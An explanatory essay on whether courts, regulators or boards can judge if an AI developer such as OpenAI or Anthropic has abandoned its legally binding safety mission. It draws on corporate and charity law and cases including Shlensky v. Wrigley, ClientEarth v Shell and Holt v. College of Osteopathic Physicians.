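# Can courts tell whether an AI developer has abandoned its safety mission?

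## How a safety mission becomes a legal duty

Some companies that build advanced AI have legally bound themselves to a safety mission, meaning a commitment to develop AI safely or for the benefit of humanity. A nonprofit foundation with such a mission controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a similar mission in its corporate charter. Until 2026, it was largely untested whether a court could determine that a developer had abandoned its mission. That spring, a California jury heard Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuse its leaders of betraying its founding purpose, and found in May that he had sued too late. On 16 November, the state's attorney general (its chief legal officer), Rob Bonta, filed his own suit. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," he wrote in a newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General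 gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock-market debut the same month was set to make it the most valuable public benefit corporation. Outside shareholders will own part of the company, but its directors need not put shareholders first.

### The legal forms

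Founders create a corporation by filing a founding document with a state, very often Delaware, where its formal name is the certificate of incorporation. People also call it the charter or the articles. One clause states the corporation's purpose. In an ordinary company this clause limits almost nothing, because the Delaware Code lets founders write that the company will engage in "any lawful act or activity". The directors, who sit on the board and oversee the managers, run such a company for the financial benefit of its stockholders.

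A nonprofit corporation also has a charter and a board, but it has no owners, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. OpenAI began this way. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* recounts that it was a tax-exempt Delaware corporation without stock, and that its board had to make sure its assets and work served the public. The purpose clause in a nonprofit's charter matters a great deal because the directors serve that purpose instead of stockholders.

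The charitable trust is an older device. In any trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for somebody else's benefit. Usually the beneficiaries are specific people, such as grandchildren, who can sue if the trustee cheats them. In a charitable trust, the beneficiary is the public, and the law requires the trustee to use the assets for a stated charitable purpose. Suppose a widow leaves her house to trustees on condition that they run it as a free library. The trustees legally own the house, but they cannot sell it and build a swimming pool with the money, even if the town would prefer a pool. In practice, the trust and the nonprofit corporation overlap, since courts, notably in California, often treat a charity's assets as held in trust for the purposes in its charter. Musk's lawsuit relied on that idea.

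A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, and how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The statute does not require the company to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, though the company's charter or bylaws may require either.

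Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press how a public benefit corporation (PBC) differs from an ordinary company (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He said that because Musk had offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing him, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could also have weighed such concerns.

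### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Care means informing oneself and paying attention before deciding. Loyalty means serving the beneficiary or purpose rather than oneself or one's friends. A library trustee breaches the duty of care if she signs a roofing contract without reading it, and the duty of loyalty if she reads it closely but awards it to her brother at double the going rate. Some lawyers recognize a separate duty of obedience to a charity's purpose, while others treat it as part of loyalty.

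The directors of an ordinary company owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, while the directors of a charity owe them to the corporation and its charitable purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, the people its purpose is meant to help. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

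A PBC's directors must balance the public's interests against the stockholders', but the Delaware Code expressly provides that they owe no duty to any member of the public on account of those interests. Someone hurt by a PBC's careless release may have an ordinary claim for the injury, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

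The consequences for directors are also mild. Delaware lets companies free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. By default, a PBC director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance properly has committed neither, though a developer could write a stricter rule into its charter.

### Standing, time limits and deference

Before a judge considers whether a mission was betrayed, the person suing must have standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. If the trustees sell the widow's library, a reader who went there every week will normally have no standing, because the loss falls on the whole public. The attorney general, who supervises charities, does have standing. In a Delaware PBC, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing requirement. When OpenAI completed its restructuring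 in October 2025, a 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so 2% was worth roughly $10 billion. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Going public therefore lets moderately wealthy individuals sue, when previously only very large investors could.

A claimant must also file within the limitation period. If the trustees sold the library in 2018, the period is three years, and the claim arrives in 2024, the court will dismiss it without deciding whether the sale was a betrayal. The period often starts only when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the wrong, so the parties argue at length about who knew what and when. Musk lost because he filed after a three-year limit had passed.

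Deference means a court accepts another body's decision without deciding afresh whether it was right. The best-known form in company law is the business judgment rule, the presumption that a court will not second-guess directors' decisions that are informed, made in good faith and free of conflicts of interest. The PBC statute gives directors similar protection. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the stockholders and the corporation if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

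Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, first applied that protection on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the dispute. A private PBC that needed money turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two representatives on its board. An independent committee of directors negotiated a deal that gave the investors debt they could convert into shares, which would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Current and former stockholders sued the committee for not looking for a better offer elsewhere. The judge held that they had not adequately challenged the committee as uninformed or conflicted, and he dismissed the claims without asking whether a better offer existed.

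He also held that PBC directors who sell control of the company need not simply seek the best price, as ordinary directors must. A court decision therefore supports Gadinis's account of the form. But the plaintiffs were complaining about money and did not challenge the committee's balancing as a whole, so the case does not settle how a Delaware judge would treat a claim that directors had sacrificed the public benefit to the stockholders, which is the claim a critic of an AI developer would want to bring.

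### OpenAI, 2015 to 2025

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It relied on donations, including $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk by OpenAI's count. In those years its founders thought progress depended more on ideas than on computers.

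By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need something like $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards.

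The hardest test of that structure came on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A majority of the directors could remove him without the investors' consent, but sticking to the decision was much harder. Within days, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft had offered Altman a new research team. He returned on 22 November, with a mostly new board.

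The episode also produced a dispute about fiduciary duty. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, that her vote violated her duties. Obsolete replied that a director of this nonprofit owed her duty to humanity, not to shareholders. The structure OpenAI had described in 2019 supports that reply, at least as to whose interests came first, but it does not settle whether the directors also acted with care. The affair ended in a negotiation, so no judge ruled on either point.

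In December 2024 the company proposed to end the arrangement. OpenAI (2024) argued that investors who could supply the capital it now needed wanted conventional shares, and that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The for-profit arm would become a PBC and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The PBC would have OpenAI's mission as its public benefit, but the duty to put the mission first would become a weaker duty to balance it against other interests.

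Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and others, fought the plan on this ground. It argued in *An Open Letter* that the founders had deliberately created a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors, and that OpenAI should be held to the plain text of its articles. In a later letter, it quoted the for-profit arm's operating agreement, in which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and complained that OpenAI had offered no equivalent for the PBC.

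Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the restructuring first came out, and Bonta's office in California worked alongside hers. Her office hired outside lawyers and the financial advisers Moelis & Company. A spokesperson for Jennings said that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. In May 2025 the company gave way on the main point. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, crediting talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders. The company would remove the limits on investors' returns, which Altman wrote had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate but no longer did.

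The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Jennings and Bonta did not oppose the deal, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions known as the 2025 commitments. One of them keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures up to halting a release, as a committee of the nonprofit's board.

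The Foundation controls the PBC on paper, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. At closing, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, and a second was to leave that board within a year. A person on both boards has two sets of duties, so a plaintiff would have to work out which role a director was acting in when making a given decision. The campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Foundation's control is also limited because others can remove the PBC's directors, though only the Foundation can appoint them. The campaign thought that how OpenAI carried out the deal might matter more than its terms.

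### Anthropic, and a developer with no binding mission

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company and has no parent charity. Its mission is the public benefit stated in its charter, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, that its directors must balance this purpose with other considerations.

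Anthropic differs from other PBCs in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a single special share, Class T, which carries the power to elect certain directors but no right to any money. It is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose and not to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Unlike the trustees of the widow's library, who hold the house itself, Anthropic's trustees hold only a vote. A for-profit company owns the models and the money and employs the staff.

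The Trust at first chose one of five directors. In 2026 its appointees became a majority of the board, as Anthropic announced when Vas Narasimhan joined. The share sale complicates that majority. By Ortutay's account, the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other stockholders elect three. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes in that second group through a special share. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the appointment needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The directors whom the Trust elects are a majority, as the filing describes them, only if one counts this seventh director, whom the founders' side can block.

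Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board if they disagree with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outsiders have also had trouble checking the Trust's exact powers. The trust agreement was not public when loops (2026) described the arrangements in early October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

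State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can intervene in OpenAI through the Foundation. They have no obvious similar route at Anthropic. They can still sue Anthropic for breaking laws that bind every company, but it is up to its stockholders to enforce the balance in its charter.

Many developers have no binding mission. Google, for example, put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, and critics have since accused it of abandoning the motto. Ortutay notes that the motto was never legally binding. A company like this can have a safety mission in the sense of a public commitment, and it may get into trouble if that commitment misleads customers or investors. But nobody can sue its directors for departing from a purpose that its charter does not contain.

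### Three meanings of "abandoned its mission"

People who accuse a developer of abandoning its mission may mean that it changed its legal purpose, kept that purpose but acted against it, or pursued it badly. The law treats these accusations differently, and much of the confusion in arguments about AI companies comes from treating them as the same.

Changing the legal purpose is the easiest kind of abandonment to see, because it leaves documents. For example, library trustees might rewrite a widow's deed so that the house can become a shop. Trustees of a charitable trust generally need a court's permission to change its purpose, which a court gives only when the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, or nearly so. A charitable corporation can amend its charter more easily, but the attorney general can challenge the change. A public benefit corporation has the most freedom,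 because the Delaware Code contains no special bar to dropping the public benefit. The board can propose an amendment and a majority of the voting stock can pass it. A developer can also leave the wording alone and move the valuable assets to a company with weaker duties. This was, in substance, the objection to OpenAI's 2024 plan, and the attorneys general could act on it before the deal closed.

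The second kind leaves the deed unchanged. The trustees keep the library sign on the door but rent the best rooms to a trustee's brother for next to nothing. This is a matter of loyalty, and courts defer least when directors had a personal stake or knowingly worked against the purpose. An AI developer's board would do the equivalent if it released a system it believed to be dangerous because investors wanted the revenue. If the developer is a charity, an attorney general could ask a court to stop the conduct, recover the assets or remove those responsible. The claim is much weaker against the directors of a PBC, because only stockholders can bring it and a failure to balance interests does not by itself count as disloyalty.

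Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, but his suit alleges deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A company can commit those wrongs whatever its charter says, so a court could find OpenAI liable without deciding anything about its mission.

Complaints that a mission was pursued badly are the most common and the hardest to win. Library trustees might buy the wrong books, open at the wrong hours and lose their readers. An AI developer might run safety tests that miss a danger other experts had warned about. These complaints fall under the duty of care, where courts defer most to directors. If the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a view that a sensible person could hold, a court will usually leave the decision alone, even if it turned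 out badly.

The same act can fall under more than one of these descriptions. Suppose a developer releases a model before its safety team has finished testing. If the directors believed the remaining tests would add little, they may have been careless at worst. If they knew the tests were revealing serious problems and released the model anyway to beat a competitor's launch, the complaint is about loyalty. The release would look the same to an outsider in either case, so a plaintiff would need the board's minutes and messages to show what the directors knew and why they acted.

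## The case for leaving safety decisions to boards or expert bodies

Some critics think courts are poor judges of safety decisions. Even if a plaintiff obtains the board minutes, and a judge can read how the directors weighed unfinished safety tests against a competitor's launch, these critics don't want her to decide whether the directors weighed them correctly. A judge hears the case only after the harm or dispute, sees only the evidence that the parties bring, and usually knows little about the technology. Some of the critics would leave these decisions to the directors, as company law mostly does already. Others would rather trust a regulator or another expert body, because directors must also run the company and satisfy investors.

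### The business judgment rule, step by step

The business judgment rule already gives the directors' side much of what it wants. *The Delaware Way*, a short public guide from the State of Delaware, calls the rule the centrepiece of the state's corporation law.

In a typical case, a stockholder objects to a board decision, such as buying another company. The loss is usually the company's, so the stockholder has to sue on its behalf, in a derivative suit. The judge starts by presuming that the directors were informed, had no conflicts of interest and acted in good faith, and the stockholder has to disprove one of the three.

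She can do so by showing that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome, as when they sell the company a building they own. She can show that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, which takes much more than an ordinary lapse. Or she can show bad faith, for example that they knew they had a duty to act and deliberately ignored it. Lists of the exceptions differ a little, and the book chapter *Why Didn’t the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?* also includes fraud, illegality and the waste of corporate assets.

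A shareholder who can't rebut the business judgment rule's presumption in favor of the directors loses the case without the judge considering whether their decision was a good one. If she does rebut it, and the directors were on both sides of the deal, Delaware courts will generally make them show that the deal was entirely fair.

Judges look mainly at how directors reached a decision and give little weight to its merits. In a 2009 case about the bank Citigroup, the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted William Allen, its former chancellor. He had written that a decision could strike a judge as anything from "stupid" to "irrational" and still give no ground for liability, so long as the directors had used a rational process or had tried in good faith to advance the company's interests.

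Directors who don't follow a careful process can lose in court. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, who had approved its sale after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and without time to study the merger agreement. But according to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, this is the only case in which Delaware courts have made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness, and the state legislature responded by letting companies rule out such damages.

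Lawyers disagree about whether the business judgment rule lets courts review the merits of a board's decision. *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine* (Bainbridge, 2004) describes one reading in which the rule is a lenient standard and courts give the merits some scrutiny. Under the other reading, which Bainbridge prefers, courts decline to examine the merits. The difference matters even if the directors would win either way, because a lawsuit that survives its early stages is worth more in a settlement. For an AI developer, the choice of reading could determine whether a judge ever examines the safety tests.

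### Hindsight, risk and expertise

The Citigroup case illustrates the reasons for the rule. Stockholders sued the bank's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the 2008 financial crisis. They framed this as an oversight claim, meaning a claim that directors knowingly failed to set up or heed a system for monitoring a critical risk. The red flags they cited were a housing market in decline since 2005, a sharp rise in foreclosures from 2006, bankrupt lenders, and billions of dollars in losses at rival banks.

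The list of red flags looks damning in retrospect, and the Delaware Court of Chancery distrusted it for that reason. People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how easy it was to foresee, a tendency called hindsight bias. The court thought it almost impossible to tell, after a huge loss, whether the directors had misjudged the risk or had judged it correctly and been unlucky. Citigroup had a risk-monitoring committee that had met 23 times in two years, and the stockholders did not explain what was wrong with it. They had in effect reasoned backwards from the loss. The court rejected their claim, concluding that the red flags were at most signs of bad business decisions.

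The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a model passes its tests, and a year later a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Someone at the developer will probably have written a memo warning of roughly this. In court, that memo will look like a warning everyone should have heeded, although the files may hold forty others about dangers that never materialized.

Another reason for the rule is that companies make money by taking risks, and a director who might have to pay for every failure would take too few. According to *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* (Truth on the Market, 2011), directors tend to be more cautious than their stockholders. A stockholder with shares in fifty companies can easily withstand the failure of one, but that company's directors cannot, so without some protection they would pass up risks their stockholders would like them to take.

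The most common reason given for deferring to boards is that judges are not business experts. This reason is weak on its own. Truth on the Market points out that judges are not medical experts either, yet courts routinely second-guess doctors who treated a patient in good faith and with reasonable information. The case for deference therefore depends largely on the argument from risk-taking, and that dependence matters a good deal for a company whose mission is safety.

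### Night baseball

The standard teaching example is a baseball case that involved no danger to anyone. In 1966 William Shlensky, a lawyer who owned two shares in the Chicago Cubs, sued to make the team install lights and play night games, according to a history by the Illinois Courts. The other nineteen major-league teams all played at night. The Cubs had lost money on baseball from 1961 to 1965, and Shlensky blamed poor attendance. Philip Wrigley, the team's president and owner of about 80% of its stock, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would be bad for the neighbourhood. Shlensky alleged that Wrigley had admitted he had no interest in whether lights would make money, and that the other directors went along with him.

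In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeal court nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges suggested reasons that a sensible director might have had. Fans might stay away from a park in a poor neighbourhood, and the ballpark's value might depend on its surroundings. The judges did not find that Wrigley had acted for these reasons, and they said that deciding whether he was right was beyond their "jurisdiction and ability". They ruled against Shlensky because he had shown no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. The example of the nineteen other teams did not help him, because directors have no duty to do what other companies do.

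Shlensky v. Wrigley could help an AI developer's board that skips a safety test its competitors run, because a plaintiff would need more than the competitors' example to win. The case would also help a board that holds back a profitable model for fear that it might harm the public. A stockholder who wants the revenue would probably lose, as Shlensky did, provided the directors could connect their caution to the company's long-term interests.

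### Climate risk at Shell

An English case from 2023 comes closer to a lawsuit over AI safety, because it concerned a large, uncertain danger and a public commitment to deal with it. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that held 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue Shell's eleven directors on the company's behalf. Shell had set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and ClientEarth argued that Shell's plans gave it no reasonable prospect of meeting the target. Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its fuel, and Shell had no interim target for the total amount of those emissions. It was also still investing in new oil and gas. ClientEarth wanted a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an order that they adopt a proper strategy.

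In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower refused ClientEarth permission to continue its claim against Shell's directors, first in May on the papers and again in July after a hearing. He did not apply the American rule but reached much the same result. ClientEarth had argued that the directors must give climate risk "appropriate weight", and Trower held that the directors should decide how much weight to give it. ClientEarth had to show that they had no reasonable basis for thinking they were acting in Shell's interests. It had considered only climate risk, which the directors had to balance against many other risks. Trower called this balancing a "classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere".

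At the hearing, ClientEarth made a narrower argument that critics of AI developers are also likely to make. It said the court need only hold Shell's directors to the strategy they had chosen, not choose one for them. Trower agreed with Shell that this made no difference, because judges who should not choose a company's strategy should not choose the means of carrying it out either.

Trower had other reasons. ClientEarth's main witness, one of its own lawyers, disclaimed any expertise in climate science or in forecasting oil prices, and accepted that there was no single agreed method for judging whether a company's targets fit the Paris climate agreement. Shell's shareholders had backed the strategy with 88% of the votes in 2021 and 80% in 2022, and Trower thought a shareholders' vote was the proper way to express a view of the directors' conduct. He also inferred from ClientEarth's holding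 of 27 shares that it was really pursuing its own policy agenda.

A better-prepared plaintiff could bring experts, which would remove one of these reasons but not the main one. Whether the main reason applies to an AI developer depends on the developer's legal form. Trower objected that ClientEarth had treated climate risk as overriding, when for Shell's directors it was one consideration among several. The directors of a charity whose purpose is safe AI are in a different position, because for them that purpose does come first. A public benefit corporation is much closer to Shell, because its directors have to balance its public benefit against other interests.

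### When raising money counts as safety

The board of an AI developer can also argue that the company keeps AI safe by building the most powerful models and earning the money to do so. If the directors sincerely believe this, their hurry to release a model is not evidence that they have abandoned the mission.

OpenAI's lawyers made the argument in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025), after a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect the company's charitable assets. The lawyers began with OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to the OpenAI Charter, the company has to be at the cutting edge of AI to carry out that mission effectively. Staying there had become very expensive. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much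 computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

The lawyers wrote that without investors' money, companies with no charitable mission would overtake the developer, and the technology might end up in the hands of a few people who were not focused on the public interest. They cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google's plan to spend $75 billion. By this reasoning, even employees' financial stakes served the mission, because they attracted people who could build safe AI.

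The petitioners had complained that OpenAI was failing to protect its charitable assets and that some of the benefit had gone to its employees. The lawyers replied that the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the for-profit arm, that an independent valuation had set a fair price for what the nonprofit transferred in 2019, and that nobody had diverted anything since. They also listed the qualifications of the directors, who included a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who works on AI safety, and very few judges know as much about national security or AI safety as these two do.

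Lawyers wrote the letter to persuade an official who was reviewing their client's restructuring, so it is weak evidence of what the directors believed. Its argument is harder to dismiss, because informed people disagree about whether a safety-minded developer does more good at the frontier than it does harm by speeding up the race, and a judge has no special way of settling this. But the argument is too broad. Almost anything that brings in revenue helps a developer stay at the frontier, so almost anything could count as serving the mission, including a decision to cut safety testing to release a product sooner.

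The most serious objection to leaving safety decisions to directors is that people other than stockholders bear much of the risk. Courts let directors take risks because stockholders, on the whole, want them to. Velasco argues in the *William & Mary Law Review* that the business judgment rule advances beneficiaries' interests in the unusual setting of business, but that the reasons for it tend to be absent from other fiduciary relationships, so it is a poor model for them. A safety mission seems to be one of those other relationships. Stockholders can spread their money over many companies and share in the profits when a risk pays off, but the people a safety mission is meant to protect cannot spread the risk of a dangerous AI system, and most of the profit goes to others. They would presumably want directors to be more cautious than usual.

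Bainbridge argues that nobody can make directors more accountable without taking away some of their authority, so courts should be reluctant to step in unless there is evidence of self-dealing. He has business companies in mind, so this does not quite meet Velasco's point. The night baseball case suggests a better reply for an AI developer. Judges could not easily weaken the rule for reckless boards alone. If they may find that a release came too early, they may also find that one came too late, when a stockholder who lost money by the delay sues. The boards most in need of protection might then be the ones that held back a release.

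### The case for regulators and expert bodies

People who favour regulators can accept nearly everything above about courts. But they object that if judges defer to boards and nobody else reviews safety decisions, directors will be checking their own work.

One argument for leaving safety decisions to an expert body is that they need continuing supervision, which courts are reluctant to provide. Trower turned ClientEarth down partly because English courts will not order a company to do something if they would then have to supervise it constantly. An order to "adopt and implement a strategy to manage climate risk" would have brought the two sides back to court whenever they disagreed about whether Shell was complying. An order to develop AI safely would be at least as bad, since every new model could start another dispute about compliance. A regulator avoids this problem because its staff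 expect to deal with the same companies year after year and can change their requirements as the technology changes.

Boards and expert bodies can also act before harm occurs. A drug regulator sees clinical trial results before anyone can buy the drug. A court normally has to wait until someone with standing has both a complaint and some evidence for it, and the developer may have replaced the model twice by the time of a verdict. Acting early matters more with AI than with most products if some of the possible harms are very large or irreversible. Something like this early review worked at OpenAI, where the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained the 2025 commitments before the restructuring closed, without a trial.

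An expert body can also gather its own evidence. It can hire engineers, ask the developer for its test results, and rerun the tests if the results look odd. ClientEarth's witness could not give expert evidence, and Trower could not seek it himself, so he had to decide on the evidence he had.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave this side its best-known theory in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He thought the essence of a court is that people take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and the judge owes them a reasoned decision. He argued that this process does not suit problems he called polycentric, or many-centred, which he compared to a spider's web. Pulling one strand changes the tension throughout the web, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern. In one of his examples, a wealthy woman left her paintings to two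 museums "in equal shares". How much a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it is getting the Renoir, so the museums could not sensibly argue about the paintings one at a time.

In another of Fuller's examples, about safety, a court holds that a railway was negligent because it had not built an underpass at a certain crossing. That crossing may be just like every other crossing on the line, so the railway now has a reason to build underpasses at all of them. But the construction might kill more people, for instance in blasting accidents, than would have died if the railway had relied on warning signs. The only parties to the case were the injured person and the railway, and nobody in court represented the people who would do the blasting.

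The example also applies to AI. Suppose a court finds that a developer should have run a particular test for hacking skills before it released a model. Every other developer then runs that test, and some move staff off a danger that worries their engineers more. Or a developer delays a model that would have helped hospitals find their own security flaws. Neither side would have had much reason to mention these effects at trial.

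Still, Fuller's argument helps the directors' side at least as much as it helps supporters of regulation. He found only two suitable methods for solving polycentric problems, managerial direction and contract. An agency that can give developers orders somewhat resembles the first, and one that negotiates conditions somewhat resembles the second, but a board of directors is the plainest example of managerial direction. Fuller also thought that problems are polycentric to different degrees. Nearly all lawsuits have some polycentric elements, and judges can handle them if they treat precedents flexibly and adjust as new cases come in. Whether a release was wise is probably too tangled a question for a court, but a court could probably decide whether the directors hid test results from their own safety committee.

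Even an excellent regulator would judge whether a model was safe enough under rules that bind every developer, not whether a developer had kept to its own safety mission. A developer with such a mission has promised more than those rules require, so it could pass every inspection while its directors knowingly put revenue ahead of the promise. Where no agency has the power to see the evidence or stop a release, leaving the decision to experts means, in practice, leaving it to the directors.

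Supporters of regulation can reply that the public needs safe systems more than it needs sincere directors, and that if officials lack a power, that is a reason to create it. They can add that officials can turn a vague promise into specific conditions and check them, and the 2025 commitments are a step towards this. If a developer broke a condition, the officials' last resort would still be to sue, but the judge would only have to decide whether the company had done something specific it had agreed to do, which courts do routinely.

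## The case that courts can judge loyalty to a mission

Deciding whether a condition has been broken is the easy case for a court. The more ambitious claim is that a court can also judge whether directors have been loyal to a general mission, without deciding what is safe.

Suppose a surgeon takes secret payments from a company that makes artificial hips, then fits its hips to all his patients. A judge can find that he betrayed them without knowing which hip is best. She needs to know who paid him, how much, and whether he told anyone. When an AI developer releases a model before testing is complete, she can likewise ask, without rerunning any tests, what the directors knew, whether they stood to gain from an early launch, whether they followed the company's own release rules, and whether they told the public the truth about the release.

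This argument is consistent with the business judgment rule because it relies on the rule's exceptions. Charity law lets a judge go further, since a charity's directors may not replace its purpose even if they honestly think a different one would be better.

### Who makes the argument about AI developers

Under the 2025 commitments, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security, so they can't defend those decisions by saying that they balanced the mission against profit. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee failed to halt a dangerous release "for commercial reasons". A claim that the committee acted for commercial reasons is a claim about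 loyalty. But a judge would also need some view of the danger, unless the committee had already described the model as dangerous in its own files.

Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, said that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, and that OpenAI's was not (Meyer 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). In Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawyers relied on emails as well as OpenAI's founding documents. In 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure".

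Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, was sceptical. She told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract can no more stop a nonprofit from becoming a business than a parent can choose a grown child's career. This is a serious problem for a donor who sues, but much less so for an attorney general, who can enforce the purpose in a charity's charter whether or not any donor bargained for it.

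### A college that stopped being osteopathic

The leading Californian case began with a dispute among doctors. Osteopaths in California were fully licensed physicians, but their training put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton and on treatment by hand. A charity, the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, had trained them since 1914. In 1961 most of its trustees decided to remove "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. They had respectable reasons, as a growing number of Californian osteopaths thought their separate degree kept them from equality with other doctors, according to *The ‘little m.d.’ or the ‘Big D.O.’*, a history of the merger between the two professions.

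Three trustees sued the other 23. The state's attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act, concluding that it would not harm the public interest. The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the appeal raised two legal questions: whether a minority of trustees could sue, and whether they would have a case if their allegations were true.

In the Supreme Court of California's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Traynor answered yes to both. He called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect". The charity could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them, and serving the public was not enough to justify another use.

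The majority trustees could argue, as lawyers for an AI developer might, that the college's articles were broad enough to include conventional medicine. The articles covered every branch of learning that then or later might pertain to "the science and art of health maintenance". Traynor agreed that the college could teach conventional medicine, but only so far as it helped to train osteopaths. He read the articles alongside the college's alleged history of 47 years, during which it had run an osteopathic school, told the public that it was one, and raised donations and research grants on that basis.

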